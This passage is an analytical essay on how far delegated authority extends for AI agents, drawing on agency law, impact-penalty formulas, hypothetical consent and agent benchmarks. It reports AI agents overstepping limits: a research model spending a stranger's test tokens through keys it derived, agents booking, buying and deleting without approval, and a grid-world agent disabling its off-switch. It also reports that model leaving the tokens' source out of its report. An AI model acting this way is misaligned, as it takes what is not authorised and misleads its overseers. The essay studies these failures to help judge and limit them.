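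The principal also has to use the probabilities as they stood when the agent acted. If vendor B turns out to be unable to deliver, she ends the week with vendor A anyway and has lost nothing by signing early. But the agent couldn't have known that when it signed, and signing gave up 400 of her expected value.

### Two formulas for lost options

AI researchers reached a similar idea from another direction. They wanted a way to stop a system from doing damage that its designers had forgotten to forbid. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many situations an agent has put out of reach:

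$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation after the agent has acted, and $s'_t$ is what the situation would have been if it had done nothing. $R(x; s)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$, and $|S|$ is the number of possible situations. The formula gives the average drop in reachability. The agent receives its reward for the task minus a constant $\beta$ times this drop. With a suitable $\beta$, the time saved by walking through the vase is worth less than the penalty for breaking it, but the reward for the omelette is greater than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

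Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced situations with goals. Their method gives the system a set of extra goals, $R_1$ to $R_n$, and calculates how well it could still achieve each of them after an action $a$, compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

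$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the system could collect under goal $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The scale is the sum of these values when the system does nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the system does nothing, and an action reduces one of them to 4, so the penalty is 6 and the scale is 20. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, this reduces the reward for the action by about 0.2. The system would still take the action for a reward of 1 but not for a reward of 0.1.

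The extra goals did not have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their tests. They explain this by the overlap between goals, since a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases. The tests used small grid worlds, and the simplest version of the method failed one of them because the agent disabled its own off-switch. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because finishing would also have ended its ability to pursue anything else.

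Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well, because a system that escapes shutdown gains abilities its designers would not want it to have. Turner and colleagues treat relative reachability as a special case of their own method. Turner returned to the method in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the extra goals with scores from separate overseers, because the original method had no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often things would go wrong.

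Both formulas measure loss, and neither contains a term for permission. The penalty for breaking the vase is the same whether the owner has told the agent that it may throw the vase out or has told it nothing. Permission could affect the result only through the reward for the task, so someone would have to decide what the task authorizes before doing the calculation. A reviewer therefore cannot use the score to determine what the agent was authorized to do. This is not a criticism of the researchers, who were trying to limit the damage from badly specified goals.

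The formulas also measure what the *agent* can still achieve. By this measure, an agent that gives up its access to the principal's bank account has lost a great deal, even though the principal has lost nothing. The principal's abilities are the relevant ones for judging a delegated task.

### Small closures that add up

An agent can pass all three questions on every action and still leave the principal much worse off. Suppose it tidies a shared drive by deleting 300 old files. No one would miss any single file, but together they may have been the only history of a project. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for military AI agents, describes the general problem that minor tool calls, each authorized, can together become irreversible. It proposes an *irreversibility budget*, in which each tool call has a score from 0 to 1. When the total reaches a limit the commander has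 set, the agent pauses until a human authorizes it to continue.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) develops the idea for companies that run many agents at once. In its main example, fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and the company can tolerate 250,000 dollars of exposure in a trading day. A warning about rising prices then gives all fifty agents a sensible reason to buy at the same time. In all 300 simulated runs, every purchase passed the limits on individual orders, but the company still exceeded its tolerance, by a factor of 2.4 on average.

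The system charges each order to the budget at a cautious estimate of what the company would fail to recover, rather than at its full price. The simulated company recovered 75 percent of an order's value on average, but the charge assumes a loss of 52 percent, which the actual loss exceeds in only one case in twenty. A 15,000-dollar order therefore uses up 7,800 dollars of the budget, and 32 such orders fill it. The system refuses the next one, even though it is within the agent's own limit. With this control, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance.

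Those results depend on accurate charges. When Mohammadi set them at half the correct level, 32 percent of runs exceeded the tolerance. When the event that triggered the buying also made orders harder to recover, 59 percent did, even though the recorded total still looked safe. The budget also blocked most of the purchases in the rush, some of which the company may have wanted. The simulation used invented prices, so it shows that limits on single actions can fail together, but not how often they do.

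A reviewer of one finished task can use the method without the software by adding up the closures and comparing the total with what the task was worth. If each purchase was reasonable until the total became excessive, the agent overreached with the purchases after that point. An agent should gain nothing by splitting one large order into twenty small ones, because the total is the same.

Simply adding up the losses can understate the total, though. Deleting either of two copies of a file does almost no harm if the other still exists, but deleting both loses the file. Addition also doesn't work where money, lost data and damage to a reputation have no common measure. Mohammadi suggests keeping separate budgets in that case, and a reviewer will often have to do the same.

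### The tokens that were "valueless"

An incident that OpenAI reported in October 2026 is a hard test for the proportionality view because the loss was close to nothing. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that on June 26 the company asked an internal research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task included putting programs on Sepolia, a network for testing Ethereum software, which costs a fee in test tokens that have no value outside testing. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not supplied a wallet with tokens in it or given the model permission to spend from an account it found for itself.

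The model first tried and failed to get tokens from services that give them away. It then wrote a script that derived account keys from recovery phrases that are public knowledge among developers. After checking 362 addresses, it found one with enough tokens. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes its reasoning, where the model raised the question of ethics and answered that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and "Sepolia valueless". It spent the tokens, finished the task and left their source out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this on September 25.

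A reviewer who relied on proportionality alone would have trouble objecting, because the payment served the task, the free sources had failed, and no money was lost. The model could have asked OpenAI for a funded wallet, which may be enough to fail it on alternatives. But the verdict shouldn't depend on that, because the wallet would still have belonged to someone else if nobody at OpenAI had been available to answer. The Block quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the model had substituted its estimate of the harm for the owner's consent. The low stakes made the act less harmful but didn't supply that consent, and tests by Zhang and colleagues had already shown that agents cross limits in harmless cases too.

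The model's estimate that the tokens were worthless was also doubtful. They had no price, but they were hard enough to get that the model searched hundreds of accounts for them. The account's owner may have been keeping them for the same purpose, and would then have had to find more. The model was also judging the value of something it was seeking for itself, and its only evidence that the tokens had been abandoned was that the key was easy to guess.

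The case is an imperfect test because the loss fell on a third party. The proportionality view compares the principal's loss with the principal's gain, and the account's owner had no share in the gain. OpenAI could not have authorized spending the tokens anyway, because they were not its own. A fairer test would involve a small loss to the principal. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes a closer case, in which an agent spent 31 dollars of its user's money on a dozen eggs, reportedly without authorization. The user could presumably afford the eggs, but that doesn't show that the user had agreed to buy them.

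### A limit on authority, not a source of it

Defenders of proportionality can reasonably reply that it limits authority but does not create it. A reviewer must first find some ground for the closure in what the principal conveyed or wanted, and only then ask whether the closure was too large. The test-currency case fails the first step because OpenAI had given no permission to spend from other people's accounts, and even a small payment needs some ground to be authorized.

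Mohammadi's budget works the same way. Ordinary access control determines whether an action is allowed, and the budget then blocks any allowed action that would push the total too high. Unused budget gives an agent no additional permissions.

The reply weakens the proportionality view, which originally required no separate ground for a closure. Someone who wants to keep the stronger version could point to trivial closures. Hardly anyone would call it overreach if an agent used two sheets of the principal's paper to print a map that nobody asked for. But that seems to be because almost every principal would happily give up two sheets. The small size of the loss is evidence that she would accept it, unless she had said "print nothing."

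Proportionality is still useful as a limit, because the words and customs of a task can authorize a kind of action without settling how much the agent may risk. Deposits are customary in venue hire, so the agent has a ground for paying one, but 9,000 dollars can still be too much. The limit no longer applies if the principal has explicitly accepted the risk. If she says "get me that venue, whatever it costs", the agent may pay a deposit that a sensible stranger would think absurd, because the money is hers to risk.

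The same holds when the principal has reasons that the agent's estimate leaves out. Perhaps one of the 40 people uses a wheelchair and only one venue in town has step-free access. An agent that compares prices and cancellation terms would see a second venue with a refundable deposit as the choice that closes fewer options, but the principal can't use that venue because it lacks step-free access.

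## Asking whether the principal would have approved

A principal who needs step-free access would approve a non-refundable deposit on the only venue in town that has it. On the approval view, an agent who knows of the need is therefore authorized to pay the deposit, even if other venues offer better cancellation terms.

The argument for this view is that a principal gives an agent authority so that the agent can carry out her will. The agent follows her words when she has said what she wants, and if she has said nothing about a particular closure, the best substitute is what she would have said if someone had described it to her. Any other standard, such as what the closure would be worth to a sensible stranger, risks replacing her will with somebody else's.

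The approval view also explains much of what the other two views get right. A task's words, purpose and customs matter because they are evidence of what the principal wants. Proportion matters because people seldom agree to give up a lot for a little, and it stops mattering when a principal wants a venue no matter what must be given up to get it. The view even covers discarding, since a reviewer can consider whether this principal would have minded losing five old drafts.

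DeMott's rule for reading instructions already includes this standard, since the agent must act as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time. Approval the principal gives after seeing the result is separate and is called *ratification*.

### Four things the question leaves open

To decide whether the principal would have approved of a closure, a reviewer first has to settle four things: whose approval counts, what facts to assume, what that person is approving, and whether they would also have accepted the agent acting without asking. A reviewer who settles these differently from one closure to the next can reach almost any verdict.

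The deleted invitation drafts show why it matters whose approval counts. Most people who organize a meeting would approve of deleting rejected drafts, but suppose this principal would have refused because she reuses the wording every year. Her wish governs if the agent knows of it, so an agent that had seen her reuse an old draft should have kept these. If nothing in her files or messages suggested the habit, the agent could fairly assume that she was like other people. What a typical principal wants is therefore evidence of what this one wants, but the agent should set it aside when it knows something more specific about her.

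Whether a principal would have approved can depend on which facts we assume he knew. In DeMott's example, a military patrol captures an enemy general, which would normally delight its commander. But the commander knows of peace talks, unknown to the patrol, that the capture could wreck. He would have forbidden the capture given what he knew, but approved it given only what the patrol knew. Since the standard is the agent's reasonable understanding, the patrol had authority, although it closed an option that its commander badly wanted to keep. So even if a principal truthfully tells a reviewer "I would never have agreed to that," this doesn't show that the agent overreached.

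An agent can also know something its principal doesn't. If it has read that a venue is about to close down, it can't justify paying the venue a deposit by saying that the principal, who hadn't heard the news, would have approved. The reviewer should combine the principal's wishes, as far as the agent could know them, with the facts the agent had.

A restaurant booking from 2026 fails this test even though the principal had delegated booking tables. In a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, let an agent made by the startup Instinct handle her dinner reservations during a trip to New York. The agent told her it had booked a table for a night when she had other plans. The restaurant charged a no-show fee of $50 a head, so she had to have the agent cancel and ask the restaurant to waive the fee, which it did. A reviewer who looked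 only at the kind of action might have passed this booking, but the agent knew about her other plans, which would have made her say no. The waiver doesn't change this, because the agent could not have counted on it when it booked.

Whether the principal would have approved the catering contract depends on how the reviewer describes it. She would approve of the whole result, a successful meeting with a cheaper lunch, but very likely not of the contract by itself. Describing the whole result is too generous, since a good meeting could excuse anything the agent did along the way. Describing only the closure can be too harsh, because hardly anyone wants to make a nonrefundable 900-dollar payment until they hear that it holds the venue. The fair description includes both the closure and what it gained, which for the catering contract is a year's commitment in return for 240 dollars off one lunch.

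Finally, a person can approve of an act and still object to not being asked first. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Yan built the same distinction into the user study of permission policies, which treated whether a task required an action separately from whether the participant wanted the agent to ask first. For example, booking an airport ride that the user has requested is required, but some users would still want to confirm it.

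Benning had a second surprise after she returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her some alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its selection, and she says she never approved it, but the agent bought her a bikini anyway. She explained that the approval step covered credit cards and the agent had paid with store credit. The agent should have waited for her answer instead of guessing it, even if she might have liked the bikini, because it had already asked her to decide.

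### Whether a hypothetical yes counts as consent

Even when all four points are settled, the principal has not actually approved anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under fair conditions. Dworkin's claim was that a hypothetical contract is not a weaker kind of contract, because it is no contract at all. Enoch restates the objection for consent, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

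1. Consent makes an act permissible because the person who gives it exercises a power, such as an owner's power to let others use her property.
2. A power has its normal effect only if its holder exercises it.
3. Someone who would have consented, but did not, has not exercised the power.
4. Therefore, the fact that she would have consented does not make the act permissible in the way that consent does.

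To illustrate an objection to hypothetical consent, Enoch compares it to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different. The objection directly threatens the approval view because, if a principal has the power to decide what happens to her money, an agent who correctly guesses what she would have decided is still acting without her decision.

A further objection is that hypothetical approval does no work even when it is present. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the 900-dollar venue deposit, it goes as follows:

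1. The deposit was permissible because the principal would have approved it.
2. She would have approved it because it secured a suitable venue at a fair price.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second holds because of a third, the first holds because of the third.
4. Therefore, the deposit was permissible because it secured a suitable venue at a fair price.
5. Therefore, her hypothetical approval does nothing to justify the deposit.

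If this is right, the approval view reduces to the proportionality view. The reviewer could assess what the deposit gained without asking whether the principal would have approved.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Several physical structures can make a material soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, solubility explains that effect better than the particular structure does. Hypothetical consent can work in the same way. An unconscious patient might have agreed to a blood transfusion because she feared death, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical agreement is what matters and the doctor needn't know the reason. As Enoch says,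 this shows only that the argument is inconclusive. A defender still has to show that hypothetical consent matters in some actual case.

Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing it. Neither patient has consented or refused. Enoch is unsure whether the doctor may treat the other patient but not the Christian Scientist, but he is sure that the two cases differ morally. The natural way to describe the difference is that only one of them would have agreed.

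Suppose two charities want the same meeting at the same price, but one has boycotted a certain hotel chain for years because of how the chain treats its cleaners. A deposit at one of the chain's hotels is an equally good bargain for both charities, but an agent that knew of the boycott should not pay it for the charity that holds to it. A defender of proportionality could count the broken commitment as a harm, but would have to ask the charity how serious the harm was, and would then be relying on what the charity would approve.

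Enoch then separates two reasons for valuing a person's autonomy, and argues that hypothetical consent can satisfy the first but can't satisfy the second at all. The first is *nonalienation*, which means that her life goes according to commitments she recognizes as her own. Treating the Christian Scientist against her faith violates nonalienation even while she is unconscious. Treating a patient who would have refused only because needles make him anxious does not, if he regards the anxiety as something to overcome. The second reason is *sovereignty*, which means that some decisions are hers to make. Enoch gives the example of a daughter who keeps the salt from her father at dinner out of concern for his health. Salt has nothing to do with the father's deepest commitments, but the decision is his once he insists.

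That conclusion supports the approval view less than it first appears to. Few people have deep commitments about venue deposits or printer ink. When an agent spends their money, they mostly care that the money is theirs and that they decide. Sovereignty also seems less relevant to an unconscious patient, whose surgeon could not have asked. The principal in the staff meeting case could have answered a message within two hours, so her situation is closer to that of the father at the dinner table than to the patient's.

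The better defence is that delegation begins with a real exercise of the principal's power. She agreed to a task, and the agent guesses at her wishes to work out how far that agreement extends. Enoch gives an example, which he credits to the philosopher Peter Railton, of a composer who seems to have made a slip in a score. Someone who corrects it may be respecting her sovereignty, since he is completing a decision she actually made. He can no longer claim that if she is present and insists that it isn't a slip. In the same way, an agent can use hypothetical approval to fill a gap in an actual instruction. The defence doesn't extend to matters the principal never delegated, however pleased she would have been, because she made no decision for the agent to complete.

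For very small closures, hypothetical approval may be merely evidence that the act is permissible. Enoch mentions the suggestion that it is fine to touch a sleeping passenger gently at a train's last stop because the passenger would have consented, and allows that this hypothetical consent may have only that role. Using two sheets of the principal's paper seems to be a similar case.

### Agents that choose what the user would approve

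In AI alignment, Paul Christiano has proposed that an agent choose its actions entirely by predicted approval. In a text hosted on Arbital, he distinguishes three designs. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action the user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take.

A user's instructions, her ratings and her informed preferences can each favor a different hotel. She names the hotel where she always stays when asked for instructions, but gives the highest rating to a cheaper one she hadn't heard of when shown a list. She would prefer a third if she knew that builders were working next to the cheaper one. A reviewer who says "she would have wanted it" could be referring to any of the three.

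An approval-directed agent estimates how highly the user would rate each action if she considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano hopes such a system would fail less severely than one pursuing a fixed goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. As long as the user would disapprove of hiding the mistake, an approval-directed system has no reason to do so.

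He also shows how the wrong kind of rating can lead it into danger. Suppose the agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes that the user knows for certain whether the bridge is sound. The user gives a rating of 1 to whatever action is actually best and 0 to everything else. The expected ratings are then

$$\text{cross: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99, \qquad \text{detour: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01,$$

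so the agent drives across. The ratings treat a needless detour as being just as bad as a collapse. If the user instead rated a needless detour at 0.995, the detour's expected rating would be 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 = 0.99505, and the agent would take it.

A reviewer who asks whether the principal would have approved should consider how much she would have minded as well as how likely she was to mind. Suppose there was a 95 percent chance that she would not have minded a file being deleted and a 5 percent chance that it was her only copy of something she needed. She would probably have approved, but an agent that knew those odds should not have deleted the file.

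An approval-directed agent can also ask the user, so it should go ahead only if doing so has a higher expected rating than checking with her. It isn't enough that she would have approved of the act if the only alternative were doing nothing. The calculation therefore accounts for the case of the borrowed book.

### How well anyone can predict a yes

The approval view works only as well as agents and reviewers can guess what the principal would have approved. Medicine has the longest record of testing such guesses. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors in many places turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who must make the decision the patient would have made. This standard is called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides it into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

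*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and others, covered 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than relatives selected by law.

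Later work has not raised the figure much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, reports a median agreement of 71 percent across studies, with a range from 33 to 100. The evidence on whether conversation helps is mixed. The 2024 review includes a 1994 study in which earlier discussion of the patient's preferences was associated with more accurate predictions, while the 2006 review found no such improvement. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), talking beforehand may only make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Similarly, an AI agent that remembers months of conversation with its user might stop asking before it gets any better at predicting what the user wants.

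High agreement can also hide a complete failure to predict individuals. A 2013 study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found 76.5 percent agreement overall. In one of its scenarios, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and 192 of 200 surrogates, or 96 percent, predicted correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always said yes would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce. In this scenario 97.5 percent of the surrogates also said yes, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, and

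$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18,$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. In another scenario kappa was slightly below zero. Similarly, an agent that guesses right about routine deposits may only have learned that almost everyone approves of them.

This bears on whether a reviewer should picture this principal or a typical one. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68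 percent, probably because the scenarios that fitted the rule were easier. Still, surrogates who knew the patient personally did no better than a rule based on what most people want.

Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008), in *Substituted Judgment*, conclude from the empirical evidence that the moral basis of the standard is unsound. The accuracy figures do not support so strong a conclusion, since a standard can be right and still be hard to meet. But they do make it risky to give a surrogate's confident guess the weight of the patient's own choice. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) also reports, from an earlier review, that about 30 percent of patients change their preferences in ways nobody could foresee, which limits what a surrogate can predict.

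These numbers don't measure how well an AI agent can predict its user. Choices about life support are frightening and unfamiliar, and most patients have never made one, while an office agent can often see a hundred earlier purchases. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the office agent's. They asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various everyday tasks, then trained a system to predict each person's answers from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. The system was right 85.1 percent of the time overall, and 66.9 percent of the time when it had no history from the user. History from only one to four earlier queries improved this second figure by 10.8 percent. When the system answered only where it was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but this left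 some decisions without a prediction.

That is encouraging for the approval view, because a little evidence about the person helped a good deal. But the study covered only data sharing, and someone's habits in sharing a birth date may be weak evidence of whether she would accept a non-refundable deposit. Participants also answered about imagined tasks, and they tended to agree with one another, which makes prediction easier.

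*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested judgments about a wider range of actions, including purchases, messages and deletions. Ten language models read 156 short scenarios and chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students had labelled the same scenarios. The models matched the majority label in 50.6 to 73.4 percent of cases, while each student matched the other two in 73.8 to 79.8 percent. The students were unanimous on only 79 scenarios. They were judging for an imaginary user, so the results show how well models match other people's sense of permission, but not whether a real principal would have agreed.

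The largest disagreement between people and models concerned actions the user had not requested. In one pair of scenarios, an agent moves a meeting either after the user tells it to or after the user asks it only to find and report conflicts. Across 12 such pairs, the students' votes for acting fell from 80.6 percent to 52.8 percent when the request was missing, and in 8 of the 12 the majority still favoured acting. Every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 points. The models behaved roughly as the scope view requires, while the students seem to have thought that the user would often not mind. Part of the models' low agreement may therefore come from applying a stricter standard rather than misjudging what people want.

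The agreement scores are also easy to reach without understanding. As with the stroke patients, a high score can come from knowing the usual answer. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words and phrases that signal missing information. The rule matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo a deletion.

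Reviewers may therefore be too tempted to use an AI model to reconstruct what the principal would have said. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues against a medical version of this, in which a language model trained on a patient's messages and other digital records predicts her treatment choices. If the records contain evidence of what she wanted, people can read it directly and in context. Otherwise, the model produces a plausible answer that reflects, at best, what similar people want.

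In favour of personalised prediction, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that a patient's own values matter most when no option is clearly best, which is also when a general rule helps least. A model might also find a pattern across a thousand messages that no relative or reviewer has time to read. But a reviewer could then ask for the messages that support the prediction and judge those. In Benning's case, her plans for the evening were enough to show that she wouldn't want a second dinner, without a model of her personality.

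## Whether harmless or unforbidden actions can exceed authority

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user called Emily asked an AI agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gave her a list, but it had already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checked the mailbox immediately and found that the threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions. Unlike Benning, who had a dinner to cancel, she had nothing to put right.

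On the scope view, the agent overreached, because someone who asks for suggestions keeps the decision for herself. The agent could have listed the messages without deleting them, and nobody who asks a colleague for such a list expects to find the messages gone. The deletions also didn't help with the task as Emily put it, because she couldn't consider a suggestion that the agent had already carried out.

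The proportionality view gives a less certain answer. If the task was only to write a list, the deletions did not serve it. A defender of the agent could argue that Emily really wanted a tidier inbox, so the deletions served the task at almost no loss. Even then, the deletions would probably fail the proportionality test, because the agent could have left the promotions alone until she had read the list. Archiving is harder to fault, since she can move a thread back in seconds. But if proportionality only limits authority that comes from somewhere else, the test does not apply to either action, because Emily gave the agent no authority to delete or archive.

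On the approval view, the answer depends on Emily. She would very likely have agreed to delete a few promotions, but it is less clear whether she would have accepted not being asked. The best evidence that she wouldn't is that she asked for suggestions. Other people might not have minded, since Pochampally's students often favoured letting an agent act without a request.

Emily lost nothing, so she may have no grounds to object. She also never told the agent not to delete emails, so it may not have broken any limit.

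### Overreach that hurts nobody

The argument for requiring harm is practical. An agent may take hundreds of small steps in an afternoon, and a reviewer who objects to every unrequested one will spend her time on trivial changes such as renamed files. A harmless action also leaves the principal with no loss to recover.

An agent that exceeds its authority without causing harm may have been lucky. Suppose it mistakes an important email for a promotion once in every 200 deletions. If it deletes five emails a day, the chance that it makes no mistake on a given day is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5 percent, so a reviewer who objects only to harm will find no fault on nearly every day. Over 250 working days, it deletes 1,250 emails, including about six important ones, although it behaves no differently on the days when it deletes those.

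A defender of proportionality can accept this by weighing the risk the agent took instead of the loss that followed. But even if the agent was so accurate that the risk was negligible, the decision was still Emily's to make. She also had to search her mailbox to find out that nothing important was gone, and she will have to search it again next time. Zhang and colleagues plausibly describe the damage as a loss of trust and of the user's sense of control, but their tests don't measure this because the user is played by a language model following a script.

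A principal can't always tell at the time whether an action was harmless, either. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing their access to files and studied the effects in 207 of them, comprising 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated ways of attacking an agent. Where they could tell when the user found out, 83 percent of users noticed immediately, 10 percent noticed later and 8 percent stayed unaware. Emily's check shows only that she missed nothing that day. One of the promotions could have contained a discount code she would have looked for in December.

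Public reports are a poor guide to how often overreach is harmless, though. Hardly anyone files a bug report about a few lost promotions, so a collection like Zhong and colleagues' leaves out most cases like Emily's. Of their 207 cases, 44 percent involved overwriting or otherwise writing to files, 39 percent deletion and 17 percent leaked secrets. Where they knew whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved a permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to reverse.

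Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to include such cases. They write each task as a contract $(I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$, where $I$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ the completion criteria and $\mathcal{O}$ the unauthorized actions. Meeting any criterion completes the task, and performing any action in $\mathcal{O}$ is overreach. In one contract, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it overreaches by using the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code.

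Agents overreached in 19.2 percent of all runs, nearly the same rate as in the runs that completed the task. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning level and software environment, and it was unrelated to how many tasks a combination completed. The same agent could also behave differently on the same task. When the researchers ran each combination three times on 30 of the tasks, agents overreached at least once in 24.3 percent of these sets of three runs. A single run without overreach is therefore limited evidence that an agent respects a limit.

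The matched pairs of harmful and harmless tasks are the closest test of whether agents treat harm as the limit. Both tasks in a pair had the same instruction and the same forbidden action, but differed in how valuable or sensitive the affected material was. The rates at which agents took the forbidden action in the harmful and harmless versions differed by about three percentage points. If agents had been weighing losses, as the proportionality view recommends, they would have taken it much less often in the harmful versions.

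Even that gap may be due to chance. A test that treats all 2,184 matched comparisons as independent gives p = 0.002, but each scenario supplies 24 of them. When each scenario pair counts once, p is 0.12. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when harm was at stake. Its rate was 17.9 percent with harm and 24.4 percent without.

In these tests, an action counted as harmless unless it had a material effect in one of ten categories, including financial loss and data loss that is hard to reverse. The harmless versions can therefore include deleting promotions or adding an unwanted reaction to a colleague's post, but not making a large unauthorized payment. They are more relevant to cases like Emily's than to expensive contracts.

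Harm is a better measure of how serious an overreach was than of whether one occurred. Emily may only need to tell the agent not to repeat the action, while a user who has lost a year's work may need to stop using the agent. A small loss, like that of the test tokens OpenAI's model took, makes an action easier to forgive but doesn't mean it was authorized.

### What silence permits

Under agency law's standard of reasonable reading, an agent's authority to do something its principal hasn't mentioned depends on what someone in the agent's position would reasonably infer from the silence. This standard avoids the results of two simpler rules. Emily never told the agent not to delete anything, so it would have stayed within its authority under a rule that allowed whatever the principal hadn't forbidden. A rule that allowed only what the principal had mentioned would have prohibited the deletion,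 but it would also have prohibited the driver from buying gasoline to take a package across the country.

That inference depends on why the principal was silent. The driver's principal had no need to mention gasoline, but Emily had thought about deletion and asked only for advice about it, which is better evidence of a limit than if she had never mentioned it. If she had written "clean up my inbox", the task would probably have included the same deletions, even though she would have said nothing more about promotions.

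The hardest cases to judge involve things close to the task that nobody mentioned. An agent asked to repair one file may notice a fault in the next one, or find an old folder beside the one it has to tidy. Zhang and colleagues included such pressures in their tasks. Some instructions gave an outcome without saying how far the agent should go, and some contained a phrase with two possible meanings. In other tasks, a tempting item lay just outside the scope, or the permitted method took more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

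In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the researchers compared such ordinary pressures with attacks, in which someone planted instructions to overstep or forged an approval. Agents overreached in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 percent under attack. The ordinary pressures also included conflicting instructions and outdated documentation, so the difference can't be attributed to silence alone. Still, the results suggest that agents often exceed their authority when nobody is trying to mislead them.

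Zhang and colleagues reject the view that a principal who gives an agent the power to delete has already given permission, and they deliberately left every forbidden action technically possible in their tests. The access a user grants is often broader than any one task needs. In a case from Zhong and colleagues, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The user had expanded the agent's access for the cleanup, and that purpose limited what the agent was authorized to delete.

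Access can still be evidence of permission when the principal grants it for the task at hand. If Emily had turned on her agent's ability to delete emails just before asking for her list, the agent would have had some reason to think she wanted it to use that ability. An ability that came with the software is much weaker evidence.

More reasoning doesn't reliably keep agents within the limits of an instruction. In AuthorizationBench, agents overreached in 19.3 percent of runs at the low reasoning level and 19.1 percent at the high level. Moving from low to high reasoning lowered the rate from 17.0 to 13.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol but raised it from 16.2 to 19.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

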